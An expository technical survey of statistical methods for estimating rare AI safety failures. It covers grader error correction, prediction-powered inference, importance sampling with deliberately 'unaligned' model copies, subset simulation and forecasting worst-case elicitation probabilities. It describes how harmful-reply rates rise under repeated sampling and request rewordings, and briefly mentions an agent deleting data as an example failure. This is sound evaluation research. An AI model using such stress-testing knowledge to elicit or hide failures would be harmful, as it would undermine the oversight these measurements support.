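Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a grader for rare failures. This grader makes 1,010 mistakes in a million conversations, while one that never flagged anything would make only 100. A better guide is the share of failures a grader catches divided by the share of good replies it wrongly flags. *HALLMARK* (2026) applies this ratio to tools that detect faulty citations. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Ranking the tools by this ratio gives the same order at any prevalence, so an evaluator can compare graders on a test set with plenty of failures, as long as the graders' error rates carry over to real use.

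Sampling crises separately also reduces the problem. Model A fails in 10% of crises, so the same grader would flag 9.1% of its crisis responses, and 99% of those flags would be correct. This assumes that the grader's false-flag rate is no higher in crises than elsewhere, which may well be wrong.

### How accurate model graders are

Several studies have compared model graders with human labels on safety questions. In *SARSteer* (2025), the grader flagged unsafe replies from models that take spoken input. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), it flagged unsafe replies from AI agents with and without memories of earlier work. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), it flagged signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developer employs four of the paper's six authors.

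| Study | Items checked | Negatives wrongly flagged | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 855 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 | 0.8% | 0 of 6 |

Most of the errors were false flags. In all 43 from *SARSteer*, the model refused a dangerous request, then added harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that on harmless prompts, graders flagged about 7.8 times as many replies as people judged harmful. Graders also miss harmful replies, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that their accuracy on attack prompts can fall close to chance, even when several graders agree.

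Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags than these tests, because a grader is unlikely to flag harmless conversations such as a request for a recipe. The false-positive rate was much lower in the Ash figures, which come from a random sample of real conversations. Even so, only 6 of the grader's 11 flags were correct, with about 1% of conversations containing signs of risk. If 0.1% of conversations contained them, about 11% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

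Percentage agreement can make a grader look far more reliable than it is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same replies in six languages. On replies in areas such as financial advice, one grader's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all its verdicts were the same, so most would have matched by chance. The graders were generally more consistent on violence than on advice.

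Human labels contain errors too. On one Pinterest policy, Dobi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, but its recall was also 8 points lower. The reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable posts in that test set.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can work back to the true rate. Let f be the true failure rate, m the measured rate, c the share of failures the grader catches and a the share of good replies it wrongly flags. Flags come from caught failures and from false alarms:

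m = c·f + a·(1 − f)

Subtracting a from both sides gives m − a = f·(c − a), so

f = (m − a) / (c − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate ruins the result:

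| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.09% | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.11% | below zero |

The correction is much safer when failures are common. The grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, caught 87.1% of matches and wrongly flagged 3.2% of non-matching pairs as matches. With those error rates, the correction leaves a measured failure rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1%.

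Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) also criticises the method for treating a test's error rates as known when they are only estimates.

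Estimating the false-positive rate precisely enough can take more human labelling than doing without the grader. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 20% of the true failure rate. Without the grader, people would have to label 250,000 random conversations. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, they would have to label about 3.1 million good conversations to estimate the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when failures are rare and the grader catches 90% of them, the correction saves human labels only if the false-positive rate is below about 70% of the failure rate. In this example it is ten times the failure rate. The disempowerment study checked its grader on 50 conversations, and even a perfect result would have been consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 6%.

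Pinterest uses the correction only when it seems likely to matter. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also estimate the graders' error rates on posts drawn the same way as the main sample, because graders may behave differently on a convenient test set.

### Checking the grader's flags and misses

Having people recheck flagged conversations is usually a better use of their time. In the example, about 1 flagged conversation in 12 is a real failure, compared with 1 conversation in 10,000 overall. Checking about 280 flags is enough to estimate the share that are real failures, with a standard error of about 20% of the estimate. Multiplying that share by the measured rate gives the rate of failures that the grader caught, which is 0.009% here. This calculation doesn't require the false-positive rate.

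This kind of review can greatly change a result. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. The researchers adjusted the figure to 5.0% after a human review, although they used only one reviewer. Reviewers also need to be accurate. If they wrongly upheld 5% of the false flags in the example, they would add 50 false failures to the 90 real ones. They should not see the grader's verdict while reviewing, since it may influence them.

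People also need to check some unflagged cases, as they do when a classifier picks the sample. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked both flagged and unflagged cases for a grader that looked for agents' posts disclosing personal information about their owners. Of 600 flagged posts, 77.2% were real disclosures, and 6 of 361 unflagged posts (1.7%) were disclosures that the grader had missed. A false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the grader missed, but the paper uses the 1.7%, which is a share of unflagged posts, and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. At these rates, if the grader had flagged 5% of all posts, for example, it would have missed nearly 30% of the disclosures.

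Only 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations in the example is a failure, so checking them at random would turn up few misses. The evaluator can instead estimate the grader's catch rate by running it on known failures. If the grader catches 90 out of 100, the catch rate is 0.9, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Dividing the 0.009% rate of caught failures by 0.9 gives the correct total of 0.01%. This works only if the known failures are about as easy to spot as the unknown ones.

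Stamatis and colleagues combined the two checks. Among 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians reviewing flagged cases found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and the chatbot gave no crisis resources, a rate of 0.015%. A random check of 600 conversations found no such failures, which by itself rules out only rates above 0.5%. The grader caught all six risky conversations in the random check, but with so few cases, its true catch rate could be as low as 54%. At that rate, the estimate would rise from three failures to about 5.5.

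### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a more general way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Let g be 1 if the grader flags a reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the human label for the same reply. The grader labels a large sample, people label a small one, and the estimate is

failure rate ≈ λ·(average of g in the large sample) + (average of Y − λ·g in the small sample)

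With λ = 1, the estimate is the grader's measured rate plus its average error on the replies that people checked. With λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the grader. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the variance, so an unreliable grader gets little weight.

When failures are rare, a random human sample still contains too few useful cases. In the example, the best λ is about 0.08, the share of the grader's flags that are real failures. With that λ, the method needs about 7% fewer human labels, which is roughly 0.08 multiplied by the share of failures the grader catches.

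*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) improves on this by dividing replies into strata, for example by the grader's score. It applies the formula within each stratum, with a separate λ for each, and divides the human labels among the strata by Neyman allocation, using the standard deviation of Y − λ·g.

In one test of how often a model's summaries were fully supported by the source documents, the stratified method with 300 human ratings was about as precise as 600 ratings without a grader. The method could save more ratings when failures are rare, because the flagged stratum contains most of them. The table compares the methods on the 1-in-10,000 example, assuming unlimited machine labels and a target standard error of 20%.

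| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 million |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.5 million |
| Random human labels, no grader | 250,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 230,000 |
| Stratified by the grader's verdict | 30,000 |
| Checking flags only, catch rate already known | 280 |

About nine-tenths of the 30,000 labels go to unflagged conversations, to find the 10% of failures that the grader misses. An evaluator who can't label that many could report the rate of confirmed failures as a minimum, along with how well the grader detects known failures.

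Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled sample to represent the traffic. If half of the human-labelled replies were failures the evaluator had deliberately collected, the version with λ = 1 would estimate a failure rate of about 5%, some 500 times too high. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid under this kind of change in the mix, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. Adaptively choosing which replies humans label can also fail with rare events. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that on one rare-event dataset, its confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

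### Comparing two models

Grader errors matter less in a comparison if they are the same for both models. Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the false flags:

m₁ − m₂ = (c − a)·(f₁ − f₂)

The better model still has the lower measured failure rate, and with the example's grader the measured gap is about 90% of the true one. OpenAI's replay tests benefit from this, since the same graders score both the forecasts and the real traffic. But the ratio between two models' measured failure rates is still wrong. If one model fails 2 times in 10,000 and another fails once in 10,000, their measured rates differ by only 8%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2.2 million replies from each model, compared with about 235,000 with a perfect grader.

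A grader's error rates often differ between the two models being compared. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, people judged 9.7% of replies unsafe without memory and 20.7% with it, a rise of 11 percentage points. The grader wrongly flagged many more replies with memory than without it, so it measured a rise of 20 points.

Correcting two models' scores with the grader's error rates for only one of them can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but scored 12.7 points lower on one grader's raw verdicts. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points, because the grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's.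 PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims if the rates differ or the grader is poor.

### Errors on the most serious cases

A grader can also have acceptable overall error rates and still miss much of the harm. Suppose it makes no false flags and catches 90% of Model A's ordinary failures but only half of its failures in crises. Because crises are so rare, it would still catch about 90% of all failures, but its estimate of expected harm would be just over half the true figure.

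This could easily happen, because the grader may also misclassify messages that the chatbot misinterprets. One Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, and the system's separate safety classifier didn't flag the code when it appeared without an explanation. If a grader misses similar messages, its catch rate on conversations that the chatbot handled well will overstate its catch rate on those the chatbot handled badly. An evaluator therefore needs known failures from each serious stratum, including some with indirect language, to estimate how many the grader misses there.

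## Estimating probabilities too small to observe directly

Even with a perfect grader, evaluators can't measure the rate of a failure that never appears in their sample. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure with a probability of one in a billion happens about every ten days. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need 3 billion failure-free replies to rule out a rate that high. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting methods from physics and engineering to estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples. They have so far confirmed their smallest estimates only on small models and artificial events.

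### Rare inputs and rare responses

A chatbot normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. The elicitation probability, e, is the probability that one fixed input produces the failure when the model is sampled once. The overall failure rate is its average over the traffic:

failure rate = Σ P(x)·e(x)

where P(x) is input x's share of the traffic.

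Suppose two models each fail once in a million replies. The first always fails on one input in a million and never on any other. The second fails with probability one in a million on every input. To catch the first model's fault, an evaluator has to find the right input, since rerunning the others will never produce a failure. The second model can fail on any input, but an evaluator needs about a million replies to see one failure. The two models also differ in how easily someone could misuse them. A user who sends the second model the same request a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

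Methods for rare responses hold the input fixed and estimate e. Methods for rare inputs usually make the model deterministic, so that each input either fails or doesn't, and estimate what share of inputs fail.

### Sending the same request 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample one or a few replies per input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times, without trying to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply. The middle column is based on one reply per request, in which the model always picked its most likely next token.

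| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also reversed the safety ranking of two models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had given harmful replies to more requests than Qwen.

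This doesn't necessarily make Llama the more harmful model in ordinary use, because the table counts requests that got at least one harmful reply rather than the total number of harmful replies. Suppose one model always complies with 1% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. After 10,000 tries per request, the second model will have given a harmful reply to about 63% of requests and the first to only 1%, but the first model's average failure rate is 100 times as high. The average is a better guide to harm when people ask once, and the count of requests when they can keep trying.

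Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge which replies were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged 1 acceptable reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even for a model that never gave one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge did better. If its false flags were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's replies. Its error rate on the other models could differ.

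### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

Even with 10,000 replies per request, an evaluator can't precisely measure probabilities much below 1 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a copy of the model that they altered to fail more often (the proposal distribution), and correct the result with importance weights, as an evaluator does after oversampling serious inputs. A reply's importance weight is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, divided by the probability that the copy would. Each probability is the product of the reply's token probabilities, which the evaluator can get from the two models.

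For example, suppose the copy writes 1,000 replies, of which 400 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/4,000. The estimated elicitation probability is then

(400/1,000) × (1/4,000) = 1/10,000

Small differences between the copy and the original multiply across tokens. If the copy makes each token in a 200-token reply just 5% more likely than the original, it makes the whole reply about 17,000 times more likely. Weights can therefore vary enormously between replies. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues blend the copy with the original and use the original alone to generate part of each reply, so the probability ratio for those tokens is exactly 1. They tune the blend on a tenth of the requests, using the cross-entropy method that Kim and colleagues applied to school maths problems.

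Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and roughly matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies per request, at probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The check is weak at the lower end, because at a probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 replies contain only one harmful reply on average. A single harmful reply is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out every request that got no harmful reply in the 10,000. Some published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far below the probabilities the researchers could check.

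Importance weights don't remove the judge's errors, so false flags can still add more to the estimate than real failures do, as in ordinary sampling. In the example above, the 600 acceptable replies have an average weight of about 1.7. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, that adds about 0.0017 to the estimate on average, which is 17 times the true probability.

Angell and colleagues also used the method to show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around the safety training. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request with an estimate of 5 in a trillion, the worst rewording had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling supported the pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100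 tries to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings.

A precise estimate for one input is of little use for predicting the probability for similar inputs. If the 26 wordings of the Phi-4 request were equally common, the average probability would be at least 1 in 17,000, more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. Most of the risk would come from rare wordings, and an evaluator could find them only by trying more wordings.

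### Training a copy for rarer events

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) find the altered copy by training it, starting from an exact copy of the original. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 replies, and the training algorithm adjusts the copy's parameters to raise a score that tends to increase as the event becomes more likely. The algorithm needs this score because the event itself is too rare to learn from at first.

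Training penalizes the copy for moving away from the original model's token probabilities, which makes it less likely to find one easy way to produce the event and repeat it. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low. After training, the researchers freeze the copy, draw new replies from it and weight them.

The researchers tested the method on harmless events whose probabilities they could work out another way, such as whether a chosen token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For each story, the researchers added up the chosen token's probabilities at every step until it appeared. The average of these sums over many stories equals the probability of the event. About a million stories were enough to measure a probability of one in a billion with an error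 of 1.3%. Counting actual appearances would take about 100 billion stories to reach an error of 10%.

The researchers then asked how many replies each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token stories, the trained copy needed about 1,100 replies on average, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even including training, it reduced computing time by an average factor of about 950. The reduction was larger for shorter stories and stayed above 800-fold at every stricter level of accuracy they report.

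This is the strongest evidence so far that anyone can measure such small probabilities in a language model, but the tests were much simpler than estimating how often a chatbot mishandles a crisis. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. Gemma-2 wrote only ten tokens at a time, and the estimates for it had larger errors. The savings also shrank for more complicated events. The best saving was 35-fold when the event was three chosen words appearing in a set order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order, though these events were also more common. For events with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or higher, training the copy took more computation than it saved.

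Real failures also have no obvious score to train on. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the score on a step the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. In a preliminary test with single words, the estimates got worse as the score tracked the event less closely.

### Rewriting one reply many times

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and borrow a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The method cuts off an ordinary reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps the new version if it scores higher on the property of interest, and sometimes keeps it if it scores lower. Repeating this many times produces a chain of increasingly unusual replies. The researchers run chains with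 different strengths of preference for high scores, then combine them and correct for the preference.

Their test model, TinyStories-8M, has 8 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. They estimated how often it writes text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. But the researchers had no independent answer to check these estimates against. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the smallest estimates changed by almost as much as the estimates themselves, so they claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude.

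Yang and colleagues later ran this method on five of their own events, with a computing budget 1.38 times as large as the one for their own method:

| True probability | Yang and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| 12 in 100 million | 9.4 in 100 million | 0 |
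| 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

The two methods did about equally well on the more common events, but the chains never found the three rarest ones. Yang and colleagues didn't tune the chains' settings to each event, so better settings might find rarer events. The method by Dorman and colleagues does have one practical advantage because it needs only the model's replies. An outside evaluator could use it on a commercial model if the company's interface let users restart a reply partway through.

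### Following a trend from a less safe model

In a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri mix the scores that a model and a less safe variant of it give to each possible next token. A weight, α, sets the mix, from 0 (only the less safe variant) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1. For example, if the mixture complied 10% of the time at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the estimate for the original model would be 0.01%.

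The 30-fold reduction in replies applies to sorting requests, not to measuring probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times out of 100, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and those it never did. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with 30 times as many replies. This doesn't show that the method estimates probabilities accurately, because a method whose estimates were all ten times too high could sort the requests just as well.

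Their method also did better than importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the less safe variant as the proposal distribution, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. They observed the straight line in one pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. An evaluator could test it by extending the line to a setting such as α = 0.95, where failures may still be common enough to count.

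### Rare inputs and single tokens

Research on rare inputs began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Wu and Hilton draw inputs at random from a precisely defined distribution and ask how often the model's output has some property. To make the problem manageable, they restrict the output to a single token and have the model always choose the one with the highest score. A failure then means that one particular token scores highest. This excludes most failures that matter in a chatbot, which depend on the meaning of the whole reply.

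"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" proposes two kinds of estimator for how often a model produces a chosen token. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other uses activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes an input. It splits each input's activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't quite true.

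*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested both kinds of method on the same models, which have only one, two or four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no suitable input and returned zero, while the pairing method tended to overestimate. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice.

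Even the known answers are imprecise for the smallest probabilities. They come from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a token with a probability of one in a billion comes up only about four times.

Later work tries to estimate these probabilities without sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper in which Wu and colleagues calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in a network. This can be more accurate than sampling, even for rare events, but the paper covers only networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs, not trained language models.

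### Splitting a small probability into stages

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare structural failure with subset simulation, which breaks one small probability into several larger ones. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, is four steps of 1 in 10:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000

For a language model, it works like this:

1. Test 1,000 random inputs and score the severity of each reply.
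2. Keep the 100 inputs with the most severe replies. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about 1 input in 10 passes.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 inputs to produce 900 more that also pass the threshold. A rule for accepting changes keeps the new inputs as common or rare, relative to each other, as they were in the original distribution.
4. Take the most severe 100 of these 1,000 inputs, set a higher threshold, and continue until the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.

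Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 this way takes 3,700 tests. If all the tests were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 tests to match it. The real error is larger, because inputs made by changing the same survivor resemble each other.

The method needs a severity score that rises gradually towards the failure. If every reply is either a complete failure or perfectly fine, there are no intermediate thresholds to set.

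Parulekar and Liu apply the same idea to activations instead of text. Their score measures how close the chosen token comes to being the model's top choice. The resulting estimates were less biased than those of the pairing method but varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. When a factor-of-ten underestimate counted about the same as a factor-of-ten overestimate, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the pairing method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. An evaluator deciding on a release might reasonably prefer the pairing method for the same reason, as long as its overestimates aren't so large that every model looks dangerous.

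### RareTrap

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation in a tool called RareTrap, which needs only to send prompts and read replies. They tested it on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failures they studied were extremely long replies and, for the open-weight models, extremely repetitive ones, both of which waste computing power.

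With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the last group of inputs, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 1 in 76. Both models chose their tokens partly at random in these tests, so the estimates reflect both rare inputs and rare responses.

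Many of the failures weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least 10% of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, so the researchers needed no further stages. Phi-4-reasoning wrote more than 20,000 tokens in response to every one of its first 200 prompts.

These rates are so high partly because of the prompts. RareTrap uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, most of which are unlikely to resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often the failures occur in deployment. Changing the second model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of a very long reply was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another.

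To estimate the probability for real use, an evaluator would need to apply the stages to realistic conversations. A company's logs are not enough, because the evaluator has to create new inputs similar to the old ones and know how common each would be. The evaluator could use a model trained to imitate users, but any errors in how often it produced unusual messages would carry over into the estimate.

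### Access and evidence compared

The table shows the smallest probability at which someone has compared each method with a known or independently measured answer.

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Response | Parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | Response | Parameters, for training | About 1 in a billion | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion |
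| Dorman and colleagues | Response | Replies only | About 1 in 90,000 | GPT-2 Small, 120 million |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Response | Token scores from two models | 1 in 100,000, for sorting only | Qwen 3, 4 billion |
| Wu and Hilton | Input | Parameters and activations | About 1 in a billion | Four-layer model |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Parameters and activations | About 1 in a billion | Four-layer model |
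| Eshra and colleagues | Input | Replies only | Four comparisons; lowest estimate 1 in 4,300 | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The figures for Dorman and colleagues come from the test by Yang and colleagues. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy at lower probabilities.

No method in the table has been confirmed to estimate very small probabilities accurately in a large model. This is partly because researchers can confirm a probability of one in a billion only by calculating it another way or running the model billions of times, and both are much easier with single tokens and small models. Access is less of an obstacle for developers, who have their own models' parameters, but outside evaluators can use only the methods that need nothing more than the model's replies.

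### Failures that the proposal never reaches

All of these methods share the weakness of assigning zero probability to any failure they don't produce.

Suppose a model fails on some input with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and half of these failures are of type A and half of type B. An evaluator builds an altered copy that produces type A half the time but type B only once in a million replies. About 99.9% of samples of 1,000 replies contain no type B failures, and they give an estimate of about 1 in 200,000, half the true value. About one sample in 1,000 contains a type B failure. That failure is weighted by five, because the original model is five times as likely as the copy to produce it, and this raises the estimate to about 1 in 200. The estimate is correct only when averaged over many samples.

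The usual run would not reveal the problem, because the failures in the sample all have similar weights and the estimate therefore looks precise. Yang and colleagues point out that chains of rewritten replies that never reach a rare event can also pass a standard check for whether they have run long enough.

Subset simulation can miss failures at the first stage. If a dangerous input lies among inputs that get harmless replies, the method doesn't favour those neighbours, so it is unlikely to reach the dangerous input. The straight-line method has a similar problem because it relies on the kinds of failure common in the less safe variant. It will probably miss any other fault in the original model that the variant doesn't make more common.

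An estimate that is half the true value doesn't look suspicious the way an estimate of zero does. A developer can check for this error by building several copies in different ways and comparing their estimates. If the estimates differ widely, at least one copy is probably missing some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because all the copies may miss the same failures.

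Ordinary sampling is the only check here that doesn't depend on guessing what the failures look like. Suppose a method estimates an elicitation probability of 2 in 100 million, and a million ordinary replies to the same input contain no failures. By the rule of three, failures the method missed could still have a combined probability of up to 3 in a million, or 150 times the estimate.

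## Forecasting the worst cases at deployment scale

An evaluator who tests 1,000 inputs can estimate how likely the model is to fail on each one, but the riskiest of those inputs is probably much less risky than the riskiest of the next 100 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call these per-input likelihoods elicitation probabilities. They found that the highest ones often rise at a regular rate as the number of inputs grows, and used this pattern to forecast the worst input in a much larger deployment. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the trend to predict how cold it is further down.

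### From 1,000 inputs to 100,000

Write p for an input's elicitation probability (rather than a share of traffic, as before). The method first converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, the score ψ is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. Every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in ψ can't produce a forecast such as 140%.

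Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the highest scores, log S follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test input and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S for each from its rank. With 1,000 test inputs, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of inputs and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
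3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, which gives a and b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment with n inputs, find the score that one input in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so −log n = aQ + b, which gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The original paper has a minus sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the form above, which follows from the line.

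A straight line in ψ means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. For example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Inputs | −log p at the threshold | Elicitation probability |
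|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The riskiest of 100,000 inputs would therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, even though the riskiest of the 1,000 test inputs failed only about 0.01% of the time.

Expected harm depends on the average failure rate over all inputs, not on the worst input's failure probability. The average is about 1.3 failures per million replies if the line in this example also holds for the less risky inputs. If the model answers each of the 100,000 inputs once, the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is about 12%. This is roughly seven times the worst input's failure probability, because many moderately risky inputs also contribute.

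### Why the highest scores might follow a line

The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. One of its central theorems concerns the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types as the sample grows. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

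1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

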